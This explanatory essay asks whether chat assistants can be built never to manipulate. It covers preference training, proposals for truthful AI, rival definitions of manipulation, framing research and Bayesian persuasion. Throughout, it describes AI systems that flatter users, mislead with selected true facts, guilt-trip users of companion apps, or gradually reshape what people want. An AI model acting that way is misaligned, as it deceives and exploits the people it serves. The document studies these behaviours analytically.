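# Can AI systems avoid manipulation entirely, and why do users often prefer persuasive answers?

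## Background: how chat assistants are trained and where the question came from

A chat assistant is a computer program that converses in ordinary written language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to look things up, draft letters, write code and get advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives.

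Chat assistants with many users can change a lot of minds. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and much of it is fine. A doctor who lays out the evidence for a vaccine is persuading rationally, with facts and reasons that the patient can examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, though philosophers disagree about exactly what counts. Few people would say they want a manipulative assistant. It is much less clear whether a developer can build one that *never* manipulates, rather than one that rarely does, and part of the difficulty comes from how developers make these programs.

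### From web pages to an assistant

Every chat assistant is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "the cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "mat" gets a high one. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

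These predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers in the model, called weights, rather than on rules written by hand. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm runs the model over existing text, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers do this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

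Most of the training text comes from the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note that the leading models rely overwhelmingly on pages collected by automatic crawlers, and that the resulting collections hold whatever passes the filtering rules, with no summary of their contents. They sorted one such collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. They also tested two filters that developers use to pick better pages. One scores pages for educational value, and the other looks for text similar to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Neither measures how much pressure a page puts on the reader. So advertisements, fundraising letters, sermons and testimonials for quack cures can end up in the training text, and a model that predicts such text well has learned a good deal about how it persuades.

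At this stage the model can repeat claims that promote other people's causes, though it has no cause of its own. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which answered a question about what cold weather shows about global warming by claiming that global warming is a hoax. People write that on the internet, and the model continued the pattern.

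A freshly pre-trained model is also a poor assistant, because it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers fix this in a second stage, called post-training. Preference training, the part of post-training most relevant to manipulation, adjusts a model to produce answers people rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

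OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers by hand. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons). OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer and give each answer a single score. The last step involved no people. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the contractors' answers.

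The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a text the user supplies, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't rule any out, which is the first reason to be careful about saying that an assistant will never do something.

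The method also leaves open whose preferences count. The contractors were not the users who had written the prompts, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, they put helpfulness first during training and reversed the order only in the final evaluation. The form contractors used to record specific faults had entries for fabricated information, harmful advice and the expression of opinions, but none for flattery or pressure on the reader. OpenAI was not looking for manipulation, so its results don't show how much there was.

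InstructGPT is old, but chat assistants are still trained in broadly the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists human feedback as one of two prominent kinds of reinforcement learning in current post-training. The other kind rewards a model for correct answers that can be verified, which suits mathematics and code. An answer to "should I leave my job?" can't be verified that way, so its score has to come from some judgement of what makes a good answer. Developers often also gather feedback from users after release and use it to make improvements. The leading companies mostly don't disclose how they combine these methods in their newest models.

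### Who wants the persuading done?

Complaints about manipulative AI cover three quite different situations, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A model sometimes persuades its user without being asked to. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a conversational model, used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient and went public with the claim. Google had not intended this, but Burtell and Woodside still count it as persuasion, and for that reason they leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion. A less extreme example would be an assistant that makes a weak business plan sound better than it is, because people tend to rate encouraging answers highly.

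In other cases, a company or another third party tells the model to persuade the user. Many firms do not train their own models. A shop might run its customer-service chatbot on another company's model and give it standing instructions that customers never see, which may include selling things. Burtell and Woodside imagine someone who asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and is told the name of a restaurant that pays for chatbot "airtime". The user takes this for a friend's suggestion, whereas they could recognize a human salesman.

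Users very often want persuasive text, such as a cover letter, an appeal for donations or a slogan. This was common from the start. Of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for some piece of writing, and one of the examples that Ouyang and colleagues made up to illustrate typical use involves the outline of a commercial for a Broadway play. These users know the text is meant to persuade, so anyone it manipulates is a reader outside the conversation, who may not know that a model helped write it.

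"Never manipulates" means something different in each case. A developer could reasonably aim for an assistant that never manipulates its own user but still writes advertisements. If a shop gives the assistant its instructions, a promise not to manipulate the user has to override the shop's wishes, even though the shop is a paying customer. A promise never to help anyone manipulate anyone is much harder to keep, because the model usually has no information about who will read the text or what they already know.

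### The proposals of 2021 and 2022

The idea of a language model that people could trust not to manipulate them developed in three texts from a few months around the start of 2022. At the time, GPT-3 was the usual point of reference, and ChatGPT did not exist yet.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes how selection can produce falsehoods without anyone intending to deceive. A system that sells products will choose the sentences most likely to lead to a sale, and if truth is not among the criteria, some of those sentences will be false. The paper therefore defines an AI "lie" without reference to intention, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth.

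Their remedy was a standard for what AI systems assert. They considered honesty, meaning that a system asserts only what it believes, but decided it was not enough. It is hard to establish what a model believes, or whether it believes anything. Worse, if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a system can easily satisfy both by believing the falsehood. So they preferred truthfulness, which an outsider can check by comparing what the system says with the facts.

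Evans and colleagues ultimately wanted AI systems to be "broadly" truthful. A broadly truthful system would avoid lies, avoid misleading people with true statements (paltering), speak clearly, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. Such a system would come close to not manipulating people. But they thought this standard was too vague to enforce, so they proposed a narrower one, that a system should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. They deliberately excluded from this standard why a system made a statement and how the listener reacts to it. This is sensible for catching falsehoods, but it leaves a serious gap for catching manipulation, because a system can meet the standard perfectly and still steer people with flattery and well-chosen facts.

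The paper offers a partial answer, which it calls truthfulness amplification. A user who suspects a problem can ask a follow-up question, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind. If it would, a truthful system has to say so or decline to answer, which looks suspicious. The idea is clever, but it depends on the user being suspicious, and the people a system has steered most successfully are the least likely to ask.

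Evans and colleagues are more careful about saying "never" than their paper's title might suggest. They say that perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, but they think a fully honest system may be possible. They also hope for a natural bright line around the worst kinds of deception that working systems could reasonably be expected never to cross.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an online forum, Beth Barnes (2021) argued that it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain correctly. She also argued that companies would not need bad motives to end up with persuasive systems, because training on naive customer feedback would be enough to produce assistants that tell people what they want to hear. By her account, marketing copy was already among the biggest uses of language models.

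In her hopeful scenario, independent groups certify some AI systems as truthful. These systems are so cautious that they are bland, and on contested matters they mostly report what different groups say. Most people browse the web through filters that remove advertisements and anything that doesn't come from a certified human or a certified machine. She also wanted tools that would rewrite a text or a video to deliver the same ideas without the charisma and rhetoric. Of everything in the three texts, these tools come closest to a machine that only informs, but they rest on the large assumption that ideas can be separated from their wording and stay intact.

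Barnes estimated a 30% chance that companion chatbots about as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner would become technically possible well before AI capable of long-range planning, but she called her figures "very made-up numbers". Five years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts tens of millions of companion app users, although it describes the real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

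In the third text, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, turned the hope into an engineering target. He proposed building models that are useful, competitive with the best systems of their day, and truthful in the sense of "rarely stating negligent falsehoods". He provisionally defined "rarely" to mean that, in ordinary use, 99.9% of the model's unhedged claims should not be negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to get one out of it within ten message exchanges. He focused on falsehoods partly because they are less ambiguous than other failures, such as negligent harm.

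Those targets are demanding, but a low failure rate can still mean many failures. If a billion people each read one unhedged claim a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand would produce a million negligent falsehoods daily. Hilton wrote that for much more powerful systems, even one sufficiently bad failure could be too many. But his target, like the narrow standard it came from, covers only false statements, so a model could meet it while flattering every user.

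### Is "never" coherent, achievable and wanted?

It is unclear whether an assistant could avoid manipulation entirely. Burtell and Woodside considered an outright ban on AI persuasion and saw little hope for it, since "Nearly anything might possibly persuade a human of something." If every answer has to put some facts first and leave others out, and those choices sway people, then a model that never influences anyone may be impossible. A model that never manipulates may still be possible if there is a workable way to distinguish manipulation from influence in general.

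If there is such a line, can any training method keep a model from ever crossing it, and could anyone confirm that it never did? Most early proposals aimed only to make a narrower fault rare.

Barnes's hopeful scenario and the one she treated as central both rest on a guess about what users like. In the first, most people prefer systems certified as truthful when they are available. In the second, assistants get their best ratings by arguing strongly for what the user already thinks and weakly for the other side, so they learn to do it more.

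## What counts as manipulation

Whether a model can avoid manipulation entirely depends on what counts as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten tactics commonly called manipulative, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgement. It isn't obvious what the ten have in common, and every definition so far fits some of them well and others badly.

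The disagreements are easier to see on examples. Suppose that chat assistants give these five answers:

- A smoker of 50 asks whether quitting is still worthwhile. The assistant describes what emphysema feels like, in frightening and accurate detail.
- A customer asks a rail company's assistant about flying instead. It lists three recent plane crashes, all real, and leaves out how rarely planes crash.
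- A user shares a short story. The story is very good, and the assistant praises it warmly.
- A tenant asks how much notice he has to give. The assistant tells him one month, without a hint of doubt. The right answer is two, and nobody meant to mislead him.
- A student asks for the case for a wealth tax. The assistant writes one from sound arguments, under a heading which warns that it leaves out the arguments against.

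The list of plane crashes is paltering because it misleads with only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same example, in which a person who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real crashes. The tactic works because listeners assume that a speaker mentions things for a good reason, in this case that flying is dangerous. Since none of the statements is false, the list would meet the narrow standard of Evans and colleagues.

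### Bypassed reason and hidden influence

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken strictly, this means the influence works without the person deliberating at all, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of the five answers counts as manipulation by this definition, because the reader consciously reads and thinks about each one. None of the ten tactics on the encyclopedia's list counts either, so the strict version is far too narrow.

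One fix is to count any influence that isn't rational, but this seems too broad. It would include the description of emphysema, because much of its force comes from fear. It would also include asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour, and dressing up for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic warnings about smoking don't seem obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. One could reply that fear of a real danger is reasonable, which seems right. But then anyone using the definition needs to know which emotions are reasonable, and this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

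Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential alternative, that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. In a fuller version of their definition, the manipulator intentionally influences people "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". This definition fits the plane crash example well. The customer sees the crashes but not how they were selected, and the selection exploits a tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. The definition also does not count the wealth tax brief as manipulation, because the student can see from the heading what is missing.

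Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out open tactics such as nagging and guilt trips. A companion chatbot that tells a user it will be lonely all evening if he logs off isn't hiding anything, yet most people would call this manipulative. For this reason, some philosophers also count pressure as manipulation, provided it falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who hold this view think only some manipulation is pressure, so the view supplements the other definitions.

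It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they point out that people may not know how an AI system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. Hardly any users know how a language model produces its text, so on a broad reading of covertness, everything it writes is covert.

### Faulty beliefs and careless influence

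In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice at hand. The ideals are those the manipulator accepts, just as whether someone is lying depends on what they themselves believe to be true. Some other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

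On Noggle's view, neither the description of emphysema nor the praise counts as manipulation, because a smoker has good reason to be afraid and a good writer has good reason to be proud. The plane crash example counts for two reasons, since it gives the customer a false belief about the risk and draws his attention to the wrong thing. The wrong notice period doesn't count, because nobody was trying to mislead the tenant. The lonely chatbot probably does count, if it can be said to try to make the user feel guilty, because he has nothing to feel guilty about.

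In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that Noggle's definition misses cases where the victim reasons well. He imagines a politician who cares nothing for the environment but notices that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters did nothing wrong in accepting good arguments, and she wasn't trying to make them reason badly. Klenk still thinks she manipulated them, because she used good arguments only as an effective way to get elected.

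Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. An influencer avoids it only if their method reveals reasons to the other person and they chose it for that, so that they would have chosen a different method if this one had revealed none. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. Feelings can help with this, so persuasion doesn't have to be dry argument. The persuader also doesn't have to share or serve the other person's goals. For example, a marketer whose poster describes the actual benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating the people who walk past it.

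On this view, the same words can be manipulation from one speaker and persuasion from another. The assistant is persuading the smoker if it describes emphysema because he doesn't appreciate how bad it is, but manipulating him if it picks whatever frightens smokers most, even if every detail is true. If the assistant would have praised a dull short story just as warmly, its praise for the good one was careless too and gave the writer no information.

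The wrong answer the tenant received is harder to classify. An assistant that was trying to inform him wasn't careless about reasons in any ordinary sense. But Klenk also requires that the method reveal reasons, and a false statement about the notice period doesn't. "Method" is probably best read as a general approach, such as explaining the rules, which usually reveals reasons even if it sometimes goes wrong. An assistant that sounds equally sure whether or not it has any grounds is closer to manipulation, which Klenk compares to bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking without regard for the truth.

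### Definitions written for AI

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation could include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't commit to a single definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it gets in training. It has intent if one can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning towards some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They also discuss a proposal that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it.

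All four are awkward to use. A system can have an incentive and never act on it, and a system with random weights could produce a manipulative message by chance, without any incentive. If the definition leaves out intent, one accidental result during training might count as manipulation. Harm is the most contentious, because someone has to decide which changes of opinion are bad for people, and that quickly becomes political. Some researchers have suggested avoiding the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring program would then count as manipulative for putting maths exercises in an order that helps students learn.

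*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation by what a model writes. The text must be likely to convince people to change or reinforce their behaviour, beliefs or preferences "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics [mental shortcuts] or misrepresenting information". It must also be likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. The definition doesn't mention intent or require anything to be hidden, which makes it much easier to apply to a model. Oddly, though, the tenant's wrong notice period could also count, because it misrepresents the facts, is likely to convince him and makes his decision worse. El-Sayed and colleagues may not have meant to include honest mistakes, but their wording doesn't clearly exclude them.

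El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by bypassing someone's reasoning, and outcome harm is the damage that results if the attempt succeeds. Either can occur without the other. You can use sound reasons to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal, and the child may turn out to be allergic to it. Someone can also manipulate you into a decision that works out well. On many accounts they have still wronged you, although other considerations can outweigh the wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that existing attempts to reduce harm from AI persuasion focus too much on outcomes.

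Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with manipulation, focuses on outcomes. The 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote would ban systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban would apply only if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause someone significant harm. A customer who takes a slower train because of three plane crashes hasn't suffered significant harm, so the ban would not stop the rail company's assistant.

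The table compares the verdicts we get if we treat the assistant as though it could have aims and assume that the definition by Carroll and colleagues requires all four features.

| Definition | Frightening facts about emphysema | Selected plane crashes | Deserved praise | Wrong notice period | Labelled one-sided brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | No | No | No | No |
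| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the warmth has an effect | Yes, if the assured tone has an effect | Only if the style has an effect |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Depends why the assistant used them | Yes | Depends whether a dull story would get the same | Probably not | No |
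| All four features (Carroll and colleagues) | No | Only if the customer is worse off | No | No | No |
| Degraded decision-making (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes, read literally | No, if the arguments are sound |
| AI Act, 2023 draft | No | Only with significant harm | No | No | No |

Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, comes closest to a clear case of manipulation. Only the strict version of the definition based on bypassing reason excludes it regardless of the consequences, and that version excludes every other case too.

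### What "never" would mean

Definitions that require intent make it too easy for an AI system to avoid manipulation entirely. Both Noggle's view and the hidden-influence view require someone who is trying to influence the victim. If a language model has no intentions, nothing it writes counts as manipulation by the model. A companion app could then send guilt trips to millions of people without the model manipulating any of them. One might blame the company, but perhaps it only wanted people to keep using the app and trained the model toward that goal without specifying how to achieve it.

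Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by defining intent without claiming anything about whether a model has a mind. One test they discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone tells the rail company's assistant that customers who hear about plane crashes now tend to stay at home instead of buying a ticket. If the assistant stops mentioning crashes, that is good evidence that it mentioned them to sell tickets. A model can therefore fail a requirement about intent, but it is much less clear what passing would prove, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it should count.

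At the other extreme, if any effect on a bias counts as manipulation, everyone manipulates, since wording and order alone can sway people. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this result by counting text as manipulative only if it probably makes someone's decision-making worse. But they don't say how much worse, so a developer who promised that a model would never manipulate would have to pick a threshold. If honest mistakes count too, the developer would also be promising that the model will never be confidently wrong about anything that matters to a decision, which is a reasonable goal but a different and much harder promise to keep.

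If manipulation has to cause harm, a developer's promise to avoid it is easier to keep. Legislators have good reasons to require harm, since a ban needs some limit and courts are used to assessing damage. But under that definition, the rail company's assistant could mislead every customer about flying every day, and each would lose only an hour or two. The 2023 draft mentions harm to groups, so a court might conceivably add up the hours, but it would still be ignoring what most of the customers would complain about, that the assistant misled them.

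Klenk's view looks more promising, because a model could either meet or fail its standard on a particular answer. Klenk suggests checking for manipulation by asking what the influencer would have done in other circumstances, which is unusually easy to test with a language model. A tester can submit the good story, then a mediocre version, then a bad one. If the praise stays equally warm, the model fails. If the praise cools as the writing gets worse, and the model points to what is good or bad in each version, then the praise is based on reasons. For the smoker, a tester can replace emphysema with a trivial risk and see whether the answer is just as frightening.

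A serious objection is that the model may not be what chooses the method. Preference training favours answers that people rate highly, whether or not those answers reveal any reasons. If training counts as the choice of method, every answer from such a model is careless, even the excellent ones, and the standard no longer separates good answers from bad. It seems better to apply the standard to how the finished model behaves. People learn honesty partly because others praise them for it, and nobody concludes from this that their honesty is fake. The objection does show that a model's respect for reasons is only as reliable as its raters' was.

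Even so, the test can cover only some of a model's answers. If a thousand answers pass, that is evidence that the model is rarely careless, but showing that it never is would take stronger evidence. Klenk also treats manipulation as all or nothing, but thinks its wrongness depends on the context. Parents often get small children to do things without explaining their reasons, and he doesn't regard this as a moral problem. A model that never manipulated in his sense would have to avoid the harmless kinds too.

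### Is the concept precise enough to build into a system?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes suspects that no precise concept of manipulation would hold up if an AI had strong reasons to look for loopholes in it. Byrnes works on the safety of hypothetical future AI that learns and forms motivations somewhat as a human brain does, and he would like to give such a system a concept of this kind so that it could avoid manipulation.

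Byrnes starts from the ordinary view that a free choice begins with the person and has no earlier cause. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated you. But choices always have earlier causes, such as a person's biology, upbringing and surroundings. The better a system can predict people, Byrnes argues, the less use it will have for the idea that some of their choices are truly their own. A very capable AI might come to treat conversation as another way to influence a predictable object.

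People also call influence "counsel" or "inspiration" when they like the result and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes points out that Dale Carnegie's book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, although a less friendly title would describe it equally well. He fears that an AI with a strong goal of its own and a rule against manipulation would gradually shift what people want and similarly classify all of this as helpful advice.

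Byrnes finds a problem with each alternative. A developer could penalise the system for any change in what people want, compared with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. But facts change what people want, so this would penalise the system for informing them. A developer could instead require that the system have no stake in what people end up wanting. This comes close to Klenk's view, and Byrnes sees much merit in it. He objects that nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands, and what people believe is closely connected to what they want.

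Klenk partly answers this by allowing an influencer to aim at a change as long as the change comes about through reasons. An assistant can work hard to make a tenant understand his lease without trying to get him to move out. But explanation often has a predictable effect on what people decide. If the assistant knows that a clear account of the lease will make the tenant leave, an observer has to look closely at its behaviour to tell whether it was trying to make him understand the lease or to make him move out.

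Commenters on Byrnes's essay gave the best reply to it, arguing that the concept doesn't have to be exact to be useful. One described a central kind of manipulation without mentioning free will. In this kind, one party tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably create false beliefs, and the other acts on those beliefs in a way that suits the first. The plane crashes fit this description exactly. Another commenter agreed that there is no sharp line but thought human judgement could draw one well enough. A user could tell an AI to avoid anything the user would consider manipulation, and to ask about doubtful cases.

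This reply is weaker against a very persuasive system, which might lead people step by step to approve of things they would have called manipulation at the start. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would be happy about the brainwashing, so people have to judge the change before it happens. Another commenter suggested asking which changes of mind people regard as legitimate. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect to enjoy it and want more, because they don't accept that way of changing what they want. This gives the judgement a firmer basis, though the commenter expects the full list of legitimate changes to be as complicated as human values.

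Byrnes declines to comment on language models, and his doubt matters less for them. Developers can write rules against paltering, guilt trips and indiscriminate praise, and testers can catch violations, without first settling what free will is. "Never manipulate" has a definite meaning in clear cases like these, but not in the grey area, because people disagree about which answers there are manipulative.

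## Whether any answer can be free of framing

An assistant could in principle stop paltering, stop sending guilt trips and stop praising everything it reads. There is a simple argument that it would still manipulate people:

1. Every answer has to select facts, put them in some order and word them in some way.
2. Those choices move people, independently of the evidence.
3. No choice is neutral.
4. So every answer persuades partly through bias.

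If persuading through bias is always manipulation, a model could avoid manipulation entirely only by saying nothing.

It's hard to deny that answering involves choosing what to include, how to order it and how to word it, but these choices matter much more for some questions than for others. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the answer "Canberra" leaves almost no room to steer them, so the claim that every answer is framed is too strong if taken literally. But people also ask assistants whether to have an operation or how to vote on a tax, and those questions can be answered accurately in many ways.

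### How much wording, order and selection matter

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) provides the best-known evidence that wording affects people's choices. University students in the United States and Canada answered short questionnaires. One group of 152 read that the US was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. With the first, "200 people will be saved". The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme.

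Another group of 155 read the same story with the options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, "400 people will die". Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same as before, but only 22% chose the certain option. This is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by how someone words, orders or selects the facts.

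Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to how people value gains and losses. Each additional life saved seems to add a little less than the one before, so saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, and the certain option looks attractive. Each additional death also seems to add a little less, so losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, and the gamble looks better.

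University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal. Druckman's *Evaluating framing effects* (2001) repeated the experiment and found an effect of similar size, though some other studies had not. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013) tested five kinds of framing, including the one used in the disease problem, on 500 undergraduates divided into ten groups. All five had a significant effect.

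The disease problem is artificial, but a study of cancer treatment is much closer to what people ask chat assistants. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients survive. Of 100 who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and the period after it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same outcomes as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

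Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures preferred radiation to surgery, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. They argue that this happens because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians, or for business students who knew statistics, than for patients, so being well informed isn't enough to protect a user from it.

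The order of questions also affects answers. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) describes an old survey that asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries. Only 36% said yes. When the survey first asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters, 73% said yes to letting in Communist reporters, presumably because refusing now seemed unfair.

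Druckman distinguishes effects like the one in the disease problem, where the two descriptions are logically equivalent, from effects of emphasis. People tend to support government spending on the poor if they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it if they hear that it raises taxes. These are different considerations, and both are relevant. An assistant could mention both, but it would still have to decide how much space to give each and whether to bring up a third.

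### When it is reasonable to react to the wording

These experiments show that framing moves people. They don't show that it always does so through bias, because sometimes the wording carries information.

In some cases, one version leaves out information that another includes. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100. A doctor can say that it cuts the risk by a third, that it cuts the risk by one percentage point, or that 100 people have to take it for one to benefit. *What do we know about communicating risk?*, a research review, describes patients with high blood pressure who received information about a treatment in different formats. They rarely refused it when they saw the relative reduction (the "third"). But 23% refused when they saw the absolute reduction, 32% when they saw how many people needed treatment for one to benefit, and 56% when they saw their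 own probability of benefiting. Most studies in this area are small, according to the review. Still, "a third" could mean a third of a large risk or of a tiny one, so patients aren't being irrational if they become less keen once they know which it is.

Equivalent descriptions can also carry different information. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that listeners learn from both a statement's content and the speaker's choice of wording. Someone who calls a glass half empty has probably seen it fuller. If speakers are more likely to use a description when some fact is true, hearing that description is evidence for the fact.

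Suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one. Doctors describe 80% of the better treatments by their survival rate, but only 40% of the others, and they give the mortality rate for the rest. A patient who hears a survival rate should then think there is a two in three chance that the treatment is better than the usual one, while a patient who hears a mortality rate should think the chance is one in four. The patients are right to react differently even if the numbers they heard are equivalent.

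Sher and McKenzie argue that people who respond to such choices of wording may be responding to evidence. Experiments support this well when a speaker describes a single proportion, as when beef is called 75% lean or 25% fat. They think it's less clear whether this can explain choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem. So it would be a mistake to treat all framing effects as good reasoning.

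Their reply is also less reassuring about chat assistants than about doctors, because the patient's inference works only if the speaker chooses words according to how good the treatment is. Suppose preference training has taught an assistant to quote survival rates because people rate those answers more highly. It will quote them for good and bad treatments alike, and a patient who takes that choice as a sign that the treatment is good will be misled by a true statement, much as in paltering.

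### A truthful prosecutor and a rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that even a careful listener can't safely trust every assistant that tells the truth. Their main example involves a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

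The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. The law then requires him to report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why.

If he doesn't investigate, she acquits everybody. If he investigates thoroughly, she convicts the guilty 30%. He does best with an investigation that always flags a guilty defendant and also flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, the judge's belief after a flag is

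P(guilty | flag) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Out of 100 defendants, the investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough to convict, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. The judge convicts all 60 flagged defendants, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

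The trick works because the judge convicts whenever she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. A thorough investigation would make her certain of guilt in 30 cases, but the prosecutor doesn't need her to be certain. He gets more convictions by also flagging some innocent defendants, up to the point where a flag only just persuades her. Her beliefs are still correct on average, since she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the true rate of 0.3.

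The investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. If she ignored it and acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70. The prosecutor, however, gets 60 convictions instead of none, and 30 of the people convicted are innocent.

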